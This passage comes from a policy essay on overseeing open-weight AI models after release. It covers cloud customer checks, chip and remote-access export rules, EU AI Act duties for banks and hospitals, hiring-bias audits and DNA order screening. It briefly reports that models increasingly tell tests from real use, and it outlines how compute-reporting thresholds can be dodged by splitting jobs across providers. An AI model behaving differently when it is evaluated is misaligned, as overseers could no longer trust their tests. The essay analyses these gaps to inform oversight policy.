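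### Verifying customers and reporting training runs

The Commerce Department proposed a broader set of duties on 29 January 2024. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The department could also have restricted customers from certain countries. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that each company would have needed a written identification programme. Companies would have had to report only the training runs they had "knowledge" of, which was fair to those that can't see their customers' work but also gave companies a reason to avoid finding out about training runs.

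The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as not enacted in 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports. The customer checks came from an order he signed in 2021, which a March 2026 presidential notice on govinfo still cites, so a future administration could probably revive them more easily than the training reports.

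Congress has considered narrower measures. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that cloud companies look like good points of oversight because they already measure each customer's use for billing and can withdraw access immediately. But a customer can divide a large job among several accounts or companies. If a job can run on ten clusters, a reporting threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Hosts would then have to compare payments, identities and timing across many accounts, which would mostly expose lawful users such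 as academics and startups to extra monitoring. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought a well-chosen threshold could still exclude ordinary work, because leading models need so much more computing power.

For open-weight models, training reports have a more basic weakness, which is that fine-tuning attacks use too little compute to stand out. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours each, whereas pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million, nearly 80,000 times as many. GLM-5.2 is about 100 times larger than the models in those attacks, but even a hundredfold increase in chip-hours would be far too small to notice. A government could still learn from training reports that a capable new model was coming, which would be useful if officials then asked the developer for tests before it published the weights.

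### Export controls on chips and rented computing

In September 2026 Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips and large data centres are the obvious candidates because they are physical, expensive and hard to copy. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods. Just Security similarly argues against controlling exports of open-source models, expecting such controls to be "porous and ineffective".

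American policy moved towards hardware on 19 November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally abolished the export category for model weights from the abandoned 2025 rule. It also requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

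The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as stopping companies from avoiding chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under official opinions from 2009 and 2014, renting out computing power didn't count as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy.

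The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to roughly 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed. With 760, it would have needed about five months instead of less than two. But 760 chips could run 95 copies of GLM-5.2 on eight-chip servers. The rule may therefore slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model abroad, but it does little to limit the use of a model that is already public. It doesn't apply to a customer based in France, for example.

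The rule counts chips across "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, which makes it harder to divide a job within one operator's network. How it applies is less clear if a company rents 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators and combines them through decentralised training. The 2,100 chips would slightly exceed V3's cluster. The government could argue that the training links the sites, but each operator might know only about its own share.

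The US government has made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips. Since January 2026, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has considered H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would allow the sale of just under a million chips, enough for nearly 500 clusters of the size DeepSeek used. Buyers must disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised access, but American officials can do little to check this inside China. Nvidia has software that can show which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on processors newer than the H200, and it can't switch a chip off.

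Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model cheaply. Another article, in Just Security, argues that controls can cause delay and still impose real costs on chip manufacturing. Delay is useful if it lengthens the lag that defenders rely on, but it won't help with GLM-5.2, which anyone can already download.

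In principle, a licence to rent chips could also require a developer to have its next model tested before publishing the weights. That would give the American government bargaining power it otherwise lacks over developers such as Z.ai. But Tang and Tran warn that each extra condition gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips, so the government could lose that bargaining power if it adds a testing requirement.

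### What banks, hospitals and employers have to check

Businesses that use open-weight models are easier to reach than most people who modify them, and many already answer to regulators. The EU AI Act classes some uses as high-risk whatever model is involved. They include judging whether someone can repay a loan, sorting job applications and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. An organisation that uses such a system is a deployer, and its main duties are to:

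- follow the supplier's instructions and make sure the data it enters suits the purpose
- give trained people the authority to oversee the system and override it
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- monitor the system, report serious incidents and stop using it if it becomes dangerous
- tell employees and applicants when the system affects decisions about them.

Public bodies such as state hospitals, and banks that score borrowers, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

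The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. A bank that uses GLM-5.2 to assess loans in late 2026 therefore has none of the Act's high-risk duties, though banking, privacy and discrimination laws already apply.

A bank that builds its own loan system from downloaded weights becomes the provider of that high-risk system, even though Z.ai remains the provider of the model. The bank will have to manage the system's risks, test its accuracy and security, write technical documentation, and register the system before using it. If it bought a finished product instead, the seller would do most of this work. Some organisations may not expect these duties. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that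 many organisations adopt open-weight models for their cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

The checks depend on what the model is used for. A bank should compare decisions for similar applicants from different groups, and confirm that it can explain each refusal. American lenders must already give rejected applicants specific reasons, and saying that the model gave a low score wouldn't be enough. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records should have doctors compare the summaries with the originals. As with a sample of modified models, finding no serious errors in 299 randomly chosen summaries would suggest an error rate below about 1%. But at 1,000 summaries a day, that could still mean almost ten serious errors daily, so the doctors need to keep checking after launch.

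For employers, New York City has required a form of application audit since 2023. A company that uses an automated tool to select job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and publish a summary. The main measure is:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women for interview, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

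Compliance was also hard to detect. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't easily check. The city's experience suggests that auditors can test applications cheaply and without the model developer's help, but that regulators need a list of who is using which applications.

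### When the developer isn't there to ask

Deployers need information that they can't produce themselves. Nvidia's page for GLM-5.2 lists the amount, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed", and does the same for the testing data. Nvidia advises anyone who builds the model into a product to test it on data from the intended use. This is good advice, but a bank that deploys the model can't learn from its own tests which uses the developer, Z.ai, considered unsafe, what failures Z.ai already knew about, or whether the bank's test questions were in the training data.

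Under the EU AI Act, a bank that builds a high-risk system on an open-weight model could be responsible for documenting information that nobody has to give it. The system's technical file should cover the origin of its training data where relevant and explain how the system uses other companies' models, but the open-source exemption frees many model providers from supplying that information. The Act also expects suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information they will provide. This applies even to open-source general-purpose models, although other open-source components are exempt. In practice, people who download a model don't negotiate an agreement with its provider.

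The bank can document what it doesn't know and choose a less important use for the model. It could also pay a host to fill some of those gaps. A contract could fix the exact version of the model, require notice of any change to the filters, and name someone to handle incidents. Banks that use the same weights could share the cost of a model audit. They could start from the published CAISI and UK AISI results, which cover misuse better than lending.

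An advantage of open weights is that deployers can keep using the version they tested, whereas the developer of a closed model can change it after the customer has finished testing. A bank that runs its own copy can keep the same version for years, and its auditors can check that it hasn't changed by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with the one in their report. The bank still has to test again when it changes its instructions, filters or connected software.

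Testing before launch won't be enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after deployment. A deployer sees real use, so its logs may hold the first evidence of a fault in the original model. Since the developer of an open-weight model can't fix every copy, the deployer may have to tell the hub, the host and its own regulator, with no guarantee that other users will hear about it.

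### People who ignore the checks

These duties mostly constrain lawful businesses. A ransomware group will ignore a requirement to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and it can rent chips under a false name or buy its own. Deployer audits are worth having because they can reduce careless mistakes and unfair decisions, but they do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. Checks on cloud customers help somewhat more, because they make it riskier to rent chips to run a large model for an attack, but they don't prevent attacks that use small models.

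One reply is that criminal law already covers fraud, hacking and making biological weapons, whatever tool someone uses, and investigators can follow payments and stolen goods without knowing which model was involved. This is a good answer for ordinary fraud, but a much weaker one for hackers whose government protects them and for attacks so destructive that punishing the attacker afterwards would achieve little.

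Governments can also control the physical steps that turn information into harm. For example, someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known threats and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for buying the DNA. These checks work the same way whether the buyer used an open model, a stolen one or a textbook. There are also far fewer DNA suppliers than people who can download a model.

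But the current checks are weak. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding, so it didn't bind every supplier or buyer, and President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. AI also makes screening harder. Wittmann and colleagues reported in Science in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

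If a filter had an independent 97% chance of catching each design, a buyer who tried ten different designs would still have about a 26% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97^10). But the orders it caught would probably alert the supplier, if suppliers share their warnings. Laboratories that make DNA on their own machines need no supplier, so the machines would need similar checks.

Screening is a better use of regulators' effort than trying to find every modified model, at least for biology. It has no close equivalent for hacking, where the attacker may need only a computer, or for synthetic images of child abuse. For those harms, society must rely more on patched software, criminal investigation and whatever the hosts of models and images can detect.

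### The few-developer assumption among hosts and deployers

The assumption that there are only a few companies to oversee fits large cloud hosts better than developers, since a few technology companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. It does not fit deployers, though existing regulators already supervise many of them. Oversight can reach lawful businesses, but not people who run models on their own machines. A host can filter requests or cut off a customer, but only on its own servers. A deployer can audit the exact file it runs and then leave it unchanged, which could make the audit unusually likely to match the model in use.

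The remaining oversight came from hosts' own terms and filters, export licences aimed at Chinese companies' access to computing, and existing laws on lending, medicine and hiring. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would not apply for another year. American cloud companies had no general duty to verify foreign customers or report what those customers trained.
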